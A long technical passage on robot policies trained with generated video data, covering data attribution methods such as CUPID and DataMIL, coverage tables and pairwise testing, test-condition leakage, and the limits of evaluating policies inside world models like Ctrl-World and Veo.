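FTP-1, a policy that uses touch as well as vision, lost little from either replacement. π0.5 lost more, and X-VLA's result depended on the world model. When X-VLA trained on data from the robot-and-human model, its success at standing a bottle upright fell from six out of ten to none. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance in a single comparison, but this was the largest of 24, which makes chance harder to rule out. FTP-1 trained on the same generated bottle clips and scored 0.8, so a developer cannot assume that a clip's value for one policy holds for another.

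This experiment shows how well generated data replaced real data, but not whether the generated data helped. If FTP-1 would have scored 0.70 after training on only the 100 remaining real trajectories, the generated half contributed nothing. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on those 100 alone, so their results cannot rule this out.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Removal experiments work for a handful of sources, but retraining a policy 12,000 times to test 12,000 trajectories is impractical. Data attribution methods instead estimate how removing each trajectory would affect the policy. A common one, the influence function, treats removal as a small change in the trajectory's weight during training and calculates how the trained policy would change.

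Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\ell(z;\theta)$ its error on a training clip $z$, and $f(\theta)$ some measure of behaviour. The influence of the clip is:

$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

The calculation is easiest to follow from right to left:

1. $\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the error on this clip. The minus sign reverses it, giving the direction in which the clip pulls the policy.
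2. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error curves. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the clip's effect.
3. $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$ converts the shift in parameters into a change in behaviour.

With $n$ clips in the dataset, the estimated effect of removing one is $-\Psi(z)/n$.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, the speed at which a robot crosses a kitchen. It trains on three recordings, at 1, 2 and 6 km/h, and minimises half the squared error, so it learns their average, 3 km/h. For the fastest recording, the error gradient is $3 - 6 = -3$. The curvature is 1 and the behaviour being measured is the speed itself, so the recording's influence is 3. The formula divides this influence by the number of recordings, and so predicts that removing the fastest one would lower the speed by $3/3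 = 1$ km/h, to 2 km/h. Retraining without it would actually give 1.5 km/h, the average of the other two.

The estimate is wrong because removing a third of the data is not a small change. With 1,000 recordings and the same gradient, the predicted and true changes would agree to within about 0.1%.

### From predicted actions to successful attempts

A developer usually cares about success, and success depends on the room as well as the policy. There is no formula for whether a cup tips over, so there is nothing to differentiate. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, got around this by running the robot and combining the influence function with a standard technique from reinforcement learning:

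1. Train a policy, run it several times, and score each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action the robot took, estimate how much each step of each demonstration made that action more likely.
3. Add up the estimates for each demonstration, counting them as positive in successful attempts and negative in failures.
4. Average over the attempts and rank the demonstrations.

For a demonstration $\xi$ and test attempts $\tau$ of $T$ steps each, this is:

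$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

$R(\tau)$ is the score of the attempt, and $\Psi_a$ is the influence of one demonstrated action $a$ in situation $s$ on the probability of the robot's action $a'$ in situation $s'$. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, its average score is $2p - 1$, so a change of 0.02 in the average score corresponds to a change of one percentage point in the success rate.

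Agia and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, which they ranked using 25 attempts. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was impossible to see. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After the researchers retrained the policy on demonstrations chosen using the ranking, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

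In another task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf. The correct movement depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations each movement appeared more often with one background colour. The policy partly learned to follow the background, and succeeded in 44% of trials. Using the ranking to remove half of the demonstrations raised this to 84%. A data engine could create the same problem by generating wet floors mainly in clips where the robot happens to turn left.

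A demonstration can rank highly without looking good to a person. A rival method kept demonstrations that people rated higher in quality, but policies trained on CUPID's selection performed as well as or better than those trained on the rival's. How much of the data was redundant varied by task. In a simulated lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, while in a task that required fitting a part precisely, removing almost any demonstration hurt performance.

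The ranking relies on several approximations. The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, so the researchers compressed the gradients to 4,000 numbers and estimated the Hessian from those. They also replaced the probability of an action, which is hard to calculate for policies that refine noise, with a simpler quantity. The ranking is noisy when there are few test attempts. It settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two simulated tasks, but took 50 to 100 on a harder one. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy.

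The provenance record should list the attempts used to produce the ranking as inputs to the selection. Failures with the altered bin determined which demonstrations were used to retrain the policy, so that bin was no longer a new condition for the retrained policy.

### Learning what data is worth

Another approach treats training as a black box and learns to predict its results. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, used datamodels, which estimate how well a policy would perform if it trained on a given subset of the data. In their simplest form, developers train many policies on random subsets, measure each one, and fit a value $v_i$ to every piece of data so that the values add up to the measured performance:

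$$\text{predicted performance}(D') = \sum_{z_i \in D'} v_i$$

$D'$ is the subset. If the pieces are whole sources, such as real recordings, wet-floor clips and evening clips, this amounts to running several experiments that remove different combinations of sources and analysing the results together.

Measuring the effect of individual trajectories can require an impractical number of training runs, so Dass and colleagues also used a method that follows the computation back through training and calculates how the result would change if each piece of data counted slightly more. This method still took several times as much computation as training one policy on all the data.

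Measuring a policy's error on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task takes less robot time than measuring its success rate. The error is an imperfect substitute, since a policy can predict recorded actions well and still fail when its small errors build up. In a simulated task of moving an object past a wall, however, selecting data by this error worked almost as well as selecting it by success. A policy trained on the best 10% of the data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on all of it.

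Across 50 simulated tasks, DataMIL improved on the best alternative by about 10%. It also did best on average in a benchmark of ten longer tasks, though not on every one. In a task with soup and sauce, data chosen for similar visual motion led to 50% success, compared with 39% for data chosen by DataMIL. Using data selected from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection from many laboratories, DataMIL outperformed the alternatives in all four real-robot settings, including one with a robot that did not appear in the collection.

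The most helpful and the most harmful clips often looked alike. Dass and colleagues suggest that this happens when similar images come with different actions, and a policy that copies the wrong actions does worse. Redrawn clips such as the wet-floor ones carry the same risk.

### Why one clip reveals little

Suppose a dataset has ten redrawn variants of one recording, and only these show how to lift a jug by its handle. The policy lifts the jug in 80% of trials if it trained on at least one of them, and in 20% if it trained on none. Removing a single variant leaves the success rate at 80%, because nine remain. Testing each variant this way therefore gives it an influence of zero, although together the ten raise the success rate by 60 percentage points.

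Adding up the individual results does not solve the problem, since ten results of zero still sum to zero. The influence function has the same weakness because it estimates the effect of a slight change to the full dataset, which contains many examples of the jug. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking ignores such interactions between examples.

In practice, variants are rarely such perfect substitutes, but each one's effect may still be too small to distinguish from the random differences between training runs. Dass and colleagues had this problem with recorded data, so they scored groups of steps. Segments of 15 steps worked better than whole trajectories on a mid-sized dataset, but scores for whole trajectories were more reliable on the much larger Open X-Embodiment collection.

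For generated data, the natural group is a family of clips with a common ancestor. Developers can find the family by following the "content" links in the provenance record, then remove all of it and retrain, or include and exclude it as a unit when fitting a datamodel. With 100 recordings and ten variants of each, this reduces 1,000 uninformative scores to 100 more useful ones. The best ancestor to group by depends on the question:

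| Group clips by | To find out |
|---|---|
| Source recording | Which demonstrated movements the policy relies on |
| Site of the first frame | Which real places shaped it |
| Realised condition | Whether images of wet floors changed how it drives |
| Generator version | Whether a faulty generator affected it |

Each clip belongs to a group in every row, so developers should not add effects from different rows. Grouping clips by the generating model's training data is less useful. For example, all 300 of DreamGen's hammering clips came from a video model trained on the same ten recordings, so they would all fall into one group.

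### Where attribution stops

Developers cannot calculate influence or fit a datamodel for the undisclosed data behind a video model or a policy's starting weights, because calculating a clip's influence requires having the clip and fitting a datamodel requires being able to train without it. The closest substitute is to give two generators the same first frames and prompts, train a policy on each set of clips, and compare the policies. This measures the effect of choosing one generator over the other, but cannot separate the effect of a generator's training data from the effect of its design.

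Attribution becomes harder even when the developer has the data. CUPID and DataMIL score the trajectories that a policy trained on directly. They do not trace influence through a generator to the recordings that shaped it, and neither paper tests its method on clips from a video model.

CUPID also needs test attempts in the condition of interest, and DataMIL needs demonstrations from it. The company with the dish-carrying robot has 40 test runs, all on dry floors. If it ranked its training data using those runs, the scores for the wet-floor clips would measure only how those clips affected driving on dry floors. The company might then delete the lowest-ranked clips, lose every image of a wet floor, and see no change in its test results.

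## Comparing the conditions trained on with the conditions tested

The company could have avoided that mistake by listing the conditions it expects its robot to meet and marking two things beside each: where the training data for that condition came from, and whether anyone has tested the physical robot in it. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the range of conditions in which the robot should work.
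2. Choose the factors that vary within that range, with a few values for each.
3. List the combinations.
4. Mark each combination by training origin and by test.

### Stating where the robot should work

Engineers call this stated range the operational design domain, a term from automated driving. For the dish-carrying robot, it might read: "indoor restaurant kitchens with level floors of tile or rubber matting, wet or dry, in any light from full daylight to night lighting, with staff walking nearby." Testing for this range has to include wet floors but not ramps, because the range covers only level floors.

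The company should write this statement before looking at its test results, because the easiest way to improve coverage is to shrink the domain. If it has tested only on dry, empty floors, it can delete "wet" and "staff walking nearby" and claim to have tested nearly everything that remains. The claim is fair only if something keeps the robot off wet floors and away from people, which would be difficult in a working kitchen.

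### Choosing factors

A useful starting list is STAR-Gen, which Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, built for robot arms. They begin with a task the developer wants the policy to perform, such as "put carrot on plate", and sort changes to it by what they alter:

- A **visual** change alters the first camera images.
- A **semantic** change alters the instruction.
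- A **behavioural** change alters the actions that an expert would take.

One change can belong to several of these groups, which gives seven possible combinations. The researchers divide these combinations into 22 axes, each a family of related factors. For example, lighting belongs to a purely visual axis, and surface friction to a purely behavioural one because it does not appear in the camera images.

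Wet tiles differ from dry ones in both appearance and behaviour, but redrawing a recording made on a dry floor changes only the appearance. By sorting factors into visual and behavioural ones, a developer can therefore tell in advance which ones an appearance-changing tool can cover. Such a tool can cover lighting fully, but wetness only partly.

The list of 22 axes needs additions for most robots. It has no axis for a person standing nearby, and the taxonomy covers one change at a time in short tasks. Restaurant staff could probably name factors that no robotics paper mentions, such as steam from a dishwasher.

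Gao, Belkhale and colleagues used the taxonomy to test three policies on four tasks and 55 variations of them. They tested each policy five times on each task and variation, for 885 trials in total. The policies generally performed better under purely visual changes than under behavioural ones, except when the camera angle was new. Performance on different visual axes had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.02 for axes from different categories. These figures are rough because they come from few policies and trials, but they are a reason not to treat success under new lighting as evidence about performance on new floors.

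A list of factors can also omit the one that matters. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy from matched starting positions, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After somebody reorganised the lab, they repeated the test from the same starting positions, and it failed all eight trials. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Something they had not matched had changed. Developers should therefore date every test and regularly repeat a few old ones, because a "tested" mark can go out of date.

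### Marking each condition

For training origin, three marks are usually enough:

- **Real:** the training data includes recordings of a physical robot in this condition.
- **Generated only:** the only training data for this condition came from a generator, and somebody has checked that it shows the condition.
- **None:** the training data does not include this condition.

Developers who use a simulator need a fourth mark, "simulated only". They should also set a minimum amount of data, such as clips from 20 different source recordings, so that a single clip does not count as coverage.

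Each condition's test status is marked "physical robot", with the number of trials; "generated world only", if the policy has acted only inside a video model; or "none". A condition stays on the unevaluated list until it has been tested on the physical robot.

### An invented example with 72 conditions

Suppose the company with the dish-carrying robot extends its recordings and tests. All the figures in this example are invented. It chooses four factors:

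- **Lighting:** daylight, evening lamps or night lighting
- **Surface:** dry tiles, rubber mat or wet tiles
- **Load:** plates, bowls, pans or glasses
- **Person:** someone within two metres of the robot's path, or nobody

These make 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 conditions. The company has real recordings on dry tiles with nobody nearby, at every lighting level and with every load, which covers 12 conditions. Its data engine redrew those recordings with mats, water and people, and human checkers confirmed that the images show 48 more. For wet tiles with a person nearby, the generator kept making the puddle vanish as the person walked through it, so every clip failed the check. The company then tested the physical robot in nine of the 12 recorded conditions. It left out the glasses to avoid breakages and ran no tests in generated worlds.

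| Surface | Person nearby | Conditions | Training images | Training motion | Tested on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry tiles | No | 12 | Real | Real, same conditions | 9 |
| Rubber mat | No | 12 | Generated only | From dry tiles | 0 |
| Wet tiles | No | 12 | Generated only | From dry tiles | 0 |
| Dry tiles | Yes | 12 | Generated only | From an empty kitchen | 0 |
| Rubber mat | Yes | 12 | Generated only | From dry tiles in an empty kitchen | 0 |
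| Wet tiles | Yes | 12 | None | None | 0 |

The company has trained the policy on 60 of the 72 conditions (83%) and tested it in nine (12.5%). Of the 63 untested conditions, three have real training data, 48 have only generated data, and 12 have no training data.

The 83% also applies only to images. The motion in every clip comes from the 12 recorded conditions, 17% of the total, so in the clips with people, the robot drives past them at the speed it used in an empty kitchen.

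Counting conditions treats them as equally common, which they are not. The nine tested conditions might make up most of a restaurant's deliveries or only a few, so the company should estimate how often each condition arises and report those estimates beside the count.

### When there are too many combinations

Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, too many to test. Software engineers partially solve this problem with pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values from different factors at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) explain in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, that most software failures depend on only one value or on a few values together. In one NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures. Testing every pair of values would have triggered 93% of them, and testing every group of three would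 have triggered 98%.

The kitchen example has 53 pairs of values, and these 12 tests cover all of them:

| Load | Daylight | Evening lamps | Night lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | Dry, nobody | Mat, person | Wet, nobody |
| Bowls | Mat, person | Wet, nobody | Dry, person |
| Pans | Wet, person | Dry, nobody | Mat, nobody |
| Glasses | Dry, nobody | Mat, person | Wet, person |

For the ten factors, 15 well-chosen conditions are enough. At half an hour each, testing them would take less than eight hours.

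The company's nine tests cover only 22 of the 53 pairs, because all nine took place on dry tiles with nobody nearby. The nine conditions in the first three rows of the table would have covered 45 pairs in the same amount of robot time.

Developers can use pairs to compare training with testing as well. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pairs that appear in two datasets, it is the share of $A$'s pairs that are missing from $B$:

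$$\text{SDCC}(A, B) = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

The company's training images contain 52 of the 53 pairs, all except wet tiles with a person nearby. Its physical tests contain 22 of those 52. The measure is therefore 30/52, meaning that 58% of the pairs the policy trained on have never appeared in a physical test.

The evidence that missing pairs predict failure is mixed. Cody and colleagues trained a network to read upright handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features and checked whether every pair of feature values had appeared in training. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network read 49% of the images correctly when all their pairs had appeared in training, and 18% when at least one had not. Images with missing pairs were harder to read, but having every pair in training did not ensure success, since accuracy on those images was still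 far below the 99% the network reached on upright digits.

The measure also worked less well for whole datasets. When the images were rotated by 15 degrees, 7% of their pairs were missing from training and accuracy was 95%. At 90 degrees, 9% were missing and accuracy was 17%. Counting the training pairs that were missing from the test images did show a relationship, but it disappeared when the researchers left out one of the four features. These results also come from images of digits, which are very different from robot data. Pairwise coverage is therefore a reasonable way to choose tests but a poor basis for predicting that a policy will succeed.

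Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, even in ordinary software. A learned policy's results can also vary under the same condition, for example succeeding in seven trials out of ten, so one trial of each pair is not enough.

Some measure of this kind is still necessary. Programmers usually judge tests by how much of the code the tests run, but this is a poor way to judge tests of a neural network. NIST suggests that measuring how well tests cover the inputs may be the only way to tell whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate.

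### What "unseen" meant in DreamGen

Developers can also make the opposite error in a table of conditions, describing a test condition as new although the policy has trained on it. For DreamGen's test in new environments, for example, Jang and colleagues trained GR00T N1 only on videos generated from first frames of ten new environments. The policy averaged 28.5%, counting partial credit, over 13 tasks in new environments with ten trials each. A policy trained only on the pick-and-place recordings from the lab scored 0%.

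The ten places in the photographs are very likely also the ten test places, although the paper doesn't state this outright. The method section says that the team took first frames of new environments for these experiments, and refers to an appendix for pictures. That appendix shows ten places and describes them as where the team ran the experiments.

"Unseen" therefore means that nobody had recorded a robot in these places, although one policy had trained on images of them. The other policy had trained on no such images, so the gap of 28.5 points measures the combined value of the photographs and the clips generated from them. It does not show how well the policy trained on them would do in a place that nobody had photographed. The team could have measured that by generating clips for only five of the ten places and testing in all ten.

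Jang and colleagues openly report taking photographs in the new places. They argue that the robot needed no physical data from those places beyond these first frames ("we only capture initial frames"), whereas earlier work had collected training data in many environments. They acknowledge that taking the frames requires some manual work, but much less than teleoperating a robot, and they describe the method as effectively zero-shot, meaning that it needs no demonstrations from the new place.

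Generating training data from photographs of a robot's future workplace is a legitimate way to adapt the robot to a new site. A company that installs a robot in a restaurant has to visit anyway, and can photograph the kitchen while it is there. If it does this for every customer, testing in photographed kitchens is appropriate because it matches how customers will receive the robot. The company should then define the operational design domain as "kitchens that we have photographed and generated training data for". A company that ships robots without visiting the site needs to test them in kitchens that were not used to generate training data.

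### Other ways a test condition can leak

Leakage occurs when information about a supposedly new test condition reaches the policy before the test, through photographs or some other route.

Developers can build a 3D model or a generated world from images of the test site, as Guo and colleagues did with WANDA, and train the policy inside it.

If the generator's base model was trained on internet video, it may have learned from footage of the test site, or of a public robot lab with the same furniture. The developer cannot rule this out if the base model's maker does not disclose its training data.

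Developers often save several versions of a policy during training, test them all, and report the best. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten trials, the best score will average about 74%, purely by chance.

An engineer might see a robot stall at the edge of a mat, generate 500 clips of mat edges, and test the robot again on the same mat. This is a sensible way to improve the robot, but the second test is no longer a test on a new mat. The same is true when developers use failed tests to decide which training data to keep.

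Training on data from the test scene can be reasonable. In their tests of STAR-Gen, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues deliberately collected 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task in the scene where they would test, then changed one thing at a time. They reported this, so readers know that each "new" condition differed from a familiar one in one way.

### Hold-out rules that follow ancestors

To keep a test new, developers hold some conditions out of training. Normally they do this by keeping the test files out of the training set, but that is not enough when a held-out kitchen can reach the policy through a photograph or a generator. The rule has to cover every ancestor. If $H$ is the set of held-out sites, then:

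$$\text{site}(a) \notin H \quad \text{for every } a \in \text{Ancestors}(\text{policy})$$

The same rule works for objects or for source recordings. In practice, it requires the following:

1. Choose the held-out sites and objects before anyone photographs or records them, and enter their identifiers in the provenance record.
2. Keep them out of everything that leads to the policy, including the data for the video model, the inverse dynamics model and the filters.
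3. Keep all clips with a common source recording on the same side of the split.
4. Before each test, search the policy's ancestors for the test site and save the result, along with the list of ancestors whose site is unknown.
5. Use one set of conditions to choose checkpoints and fix problems, and a separate set for the final result.
6. Once a final test has influenced any decision about the policy, move its conditions to the development set and find new ones.

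When the base model's training data is undisclosed, researchers can test in a place that did not exist when the model's maker collected that data, such as a newly fitted kitchen. The model cannot have trained on footage of that kitchen, although it may resemble thousands of others in the data.

The word "unseen" covers several different situations, so a more exact description helps:

| What the policy's ancestors include | Accurate description |
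|---|---|
| Robot recordings from the test site | Familiar site |
| Photographs or a reconstruction of the site, but no robot recordings | No robot recordings from this site |
| Nothing known from the site, but a base model with undisclosed data | Site absent from the developer's own data |
| Nothing from the site, which is newer than all the training data | New site |

DreamGen's ten environments belong in the second row.

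### Does training origin matter if the tests are good?

A sceptic could object that examining the training data is unnecessary, because if the robot can cross a wet floor, nobody needs to know whether it learned from camera footage or generated footage.

This is correct when the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the company picks 400 deliveries at random from normal operation, with a person ready to stop the robot, and 388 succeed, 97% is a good estimate of the success rate, regardless of what data the policy was trained on.

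Few developers can test this way before they sell a robot, and even a random sample can miss rare conditions. If one delivery in 500 involves a wet floor and a person nearby, there is a 45% chance that none of the 400 will include both. The estimate also applies only to kitchens like the ones in the sample.

When tests do not cover all the conditions of real use, someone has to predict how the robot will behave in the rest, and knowing where the training data came from helps. The company has real recordings of the robot carrying glasses across dry tiles and has tested it there with three other loads, so predicting how it will carry glasses there requires little extrapolation. For wet tiles, the company has images of water combined with motion recorded on a dry floor, which provide much less evidence for a prediction. The origin of the training data also shows whether a test condition was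 new to the robot, which the test result alone cannot show.

Training a policy on a condition is no evidence that it will succeed in that condition. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues compared two versions of a policy called OpenVLA, one of which had trained on a much larger collection of robot data. With the larger collection, average success on changes that were both visual and behavioural rose from 22% to 48%. But performance did not significantly improve with new camera angles or objects of a different shape, two of the areas where the original version had struggled most.

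### Choosing what to test next

When robot time is limited, developers should first test conditions that are common in use, where a failure would do the most harm, and where they have the least evidence. A failure would be especially harmful in the 12 conditions with wet tiles and a person nearby, and the company has no evidence for any of them.

Pairs can help a developer decide the order of tests. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses set differences to choose which data to label next, and a developer can similarly test the condition with the most untested pairs next. In the example, this would be glasses on wet tiles with a person nearby, where all six pairs are new.

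That would be a bad first test. Someone could get hurt, and if the robot failed, the company would not know whether the water, the glasses or the person was responsible. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in their survey that when several things change together, it is hard to tell what the robot needs to adapt to. It is better to start by changing one factor at a time, beginning with plates on wet tiles in an empty kitchen, and to use a dummy before a real person. Combinations can follow, and nine more conditions would cover the remaining 31 pairs, for a total of 18. If the company had planned for pairs from the beginning, it would have needed only 12 conditions.

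The STAR-Gen results suggest giving priority to factors that change what the robot must do. By that reasoning, the company's next trials should test surfaces and people rather than a fourth level of lighting.

A list of test conditions written by a developer will still reflect that developer's lab. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) widened its tests by letting other people choose them. Evaluators at seven universities each received two policies without knowing which they were. They arranged whatever scene they liked in front of a robot arm, wrote an instruction, ran both policies from closely matched starting positions, and said which did better. The project made 612 comparisons among seven policies. After each one, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

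The rankings from these paired comparisons matched the full results more closely than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. RoboArena had some advantage here, because the full results came from the same scenes as the paired comparisons. Still, about 100 paired comparisons were enough for a good ranking, so letting evaluators vary the scenes did not make testing much less efficient.

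RoboArena mainly ranks policies, and the best of seven may still fail often. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that the design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. Evaluators who can choose any scene may never choose a wet floor, so this kind of testing should supplement a planned list of test conditions.

The company could borrow the idea by asking staff at several restaurants to set up deliveries they think might go wrong. Someone would then note the lighting, surface, load and people for each delivery and add the trials to the table. Atreya and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the lighting and clutter in their scenes. Doing the same would save work, but the accuracy they report, about 95%, is for sorting tasks into types. If the company later trains on recordings of these trials, it has to mark those restaurants as familiar and find others for its next test.

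## Testing a policy inside a generated world

Testing a policy on a physical robot is dangerous when the floor is wet and a person is nearby. Developers can instead connect the policy to a world foundation model and run it in generated video of a kitchen. Such a test costs little and puts nobody at risk, but the reliability of its result depends on how accurately the model predicts the effects of the robot's actions.

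### How a generated test works

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, describe a typical system, built for a robot arm with three cameras:

1. The developers supply the first camera images and an instruction, such as "close the laptop".
2. The policy chooses its next actions from those images, as it would on a robot.
3. The world model takes the images and the actions and predicts what the cameras would show over the next second.
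4. The policy chooses its next actions from the predicted images, and the cycle repeats about 20 times.
5. A judge, in this case a person, watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

With $\pi$ for the policy, $W$ for the world model and a hat for predicted images, each cycle is:

$$a_{t+1:t+H} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{o}_t, l) \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1:t+H} \sim W(\cdot \mid \hat{o}_t,\ a_{t+1:t+H})$$

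Testing a policy in a generated world is a closed loop, because each prediction becomes the input for the next step. A small error in one second of video can therefore change everything that follows. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models using 2,989 paired trajectories and found that a good test world has to follow the policy's actions faithfully over a long run, which matters more than how realistic the frames look.

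In some published tests, the policy does not react to generated images. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the world model received a starting image and the full sequence of actions for each attempt, and predicted only how the attempt would end. Across six policies and 90 matched sessions, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. The model predicted success rates very well, but the test does not show how the policies would have behaved if they had been reacting to generated images.

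### Why developers want it

Physical testing is slow. Ma and colleagues cite one evaluation in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. The humanoid robot maker 1X estimates that fully testing one policy in a variety of homes takes days to weeks, and a single round of training can produce dozens of candidate policies.

A generated world may be the only place to test a policy under dangerous conditions. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace. They then ran a policy in a version of the video generator Veo 2 that they had fine-tuned on robot data. When told to grab a red block quickly, the generated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers then staged both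 scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

These examples show that a generated test can find real dangers before anyone gets hurt, but not how many dangers it misses. To measure that, the researchers would have had to stage scenes in which the video model predicted no problem.

### When training and testing share a generator

Suppose the restaurant company's generator shows a robot braking on wet tiles exactly as it would on dry ones. A policy trained on clips from this generator learns to brake late. When the company tests the policy in the same generator, the robot brakes late but still stops in time, and the judge records a success. Another 10,000 generated trials would give the same result, but on a real wet floor the robot would slide.

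A test can still be useful when the same generator produced both the training data and the test world. If the policy ignores people and the generator draws collisions correctly, the test will reveal the problem. But the test cannot reveal mistakes that the policy learned from the generator's errors, because the test world contains those errors too.

Keeping only successful attempts for training can make this worse. Guo and colleagues used Ctrl-World both to evaluate policies and to produce training data for one of them, π0.5. They generated 400 attempts per task, kept the 25 to 50 that people judged successful, and trained the policy on those. If a world model wrongly turned 3% of attempts into convincing successes, the 400 attempts would include 12 false successes, which would make up 30% of a training set of 40 clips. The policy would learn movements that work only in the generated world,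 and a test in that world would count them as successes again.

After this training, success on unfamiliar instructions and objects rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Those figures average four groups of tasks, including one with new objects such as a stapler, where success rose from 25% to 75%. Guo and colleagues do not state whether they ran these trials on the physical robot or in Ctrl-World. They used the robot elsewhere in the study, so physical trials are plausible. If the trials were physical, the rise is strong evidence that the generated data helped. If they took place in Ctrl-World, the policy was tested in the world that had produced its training data, and the rise could partly reflect Ctrl-World's errors.

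Guo and colleagues expect that Ctrl-World helps a policy interpret instructions, but is not yet accurate enough to improve how well the policy carries out familiar ones.

Ctrl-World was trained on the DROID recordings, and the policies it evaluates are versions adapted to the same dataset. Both may therefore have had little training on situations that are rare in DROID, so the world model is likely to be least reliable in the situations where the policy most needs testing.

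### Ranking policies and predicting success rates

A world model can be good at showing which policy is better but bad at predicting how often each will succeed. Guo and colleagues ran three policies on seven tasks, both on a robot and in Ctrl-World. Averaging their results over the tasks gives:

| Policy | Success on the robot | Success in Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 48% | 29% |
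| π0.5 | 76% | 49% |

Ctrl-World ranked the three policies correctly but underestimated their success rates by 15 to 27 percentage points. A developer could use it to choose the best of the three, but one who required a success rate of 70% would reject a policy that met the requirement.

As with DreamGen Bench's automatic judges, a high correlation can hide this kind of error. Researchers often report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which concerns only the order:

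$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the test orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $n$ is the number of policies. For each policy, the formula takes the worst ordering mistake that involves it, measured by the real difference in success, then averages these values over all policies. If a test compares only two policies, with real success rates of 70% and 60%, and puts them in the wrong order, the MMRV is 0.10. If the real rates were 70% and 69%, it would be 0.01, because confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm.

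The DeepMind researchers checked their system against more than 1,600 physical trials. They first compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately but, like Ctrl-World, underestimated their success rates.

They then changed the scenes in four ways: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. An image editor produced the changed scenes for the video model, and the team built matching ones in the lab. For the policy that had performed best in the original scenes, predicted and real success across these changes correlated at 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. The model correctly predicted that a new object would reduce success the most and the soft toys the least. The correlation is rough because there were so few kinds of change, but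 testing in real versions of the changed scenes gives much better evidence than a comparison in familiar conditions alone.

The study has limits that matter for a kitchen robot. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and the model had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Even the ranking of policies can depend on the generator's settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares three policies in five world models. The generator in each model turns noise into an image over a series of sampling steps. When the researchers cut the number of steps to two, some of the world models ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA was better on the real robot. Automatic judges add further errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) finds that its judge was more lenient than people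 and sometimes awarded a success when the scene had hardly changed.

Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* presents early results from eight policies as a sign that world models could be a practical substitute for hardware tests. That is reasonable for choosing which policies to test on the robot, but the results from Ctrl-World and Veo do not support using world models to predict how often a robot will succeed.

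### When a generated world hides failures

Ctrl-World and Veo underestimated how well policies performed. Overestimating performance is more dangerous, and world models are likely to do it because most of the robot recordings they are trained on show successful attempts.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this optimism bias. They altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. For models that take text instead of motor commands, they described the failure in words. They tested whether 12 model configurations would show the task failing. Depending on the configuration, the model showed the failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases.

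Training a model to do better on normal actions sometimes made it worse at showing failures. Before further training on recordings of the GR1 humanoid, the smaller DreamDojo model completed 14% of tasks when given normal actions and preserved 48.7% of failures. Afterward, it completed 92% but preserved only 23.1%. The larger DreamDojo model preserved even fewer failures, 12.8% both before and after this training.

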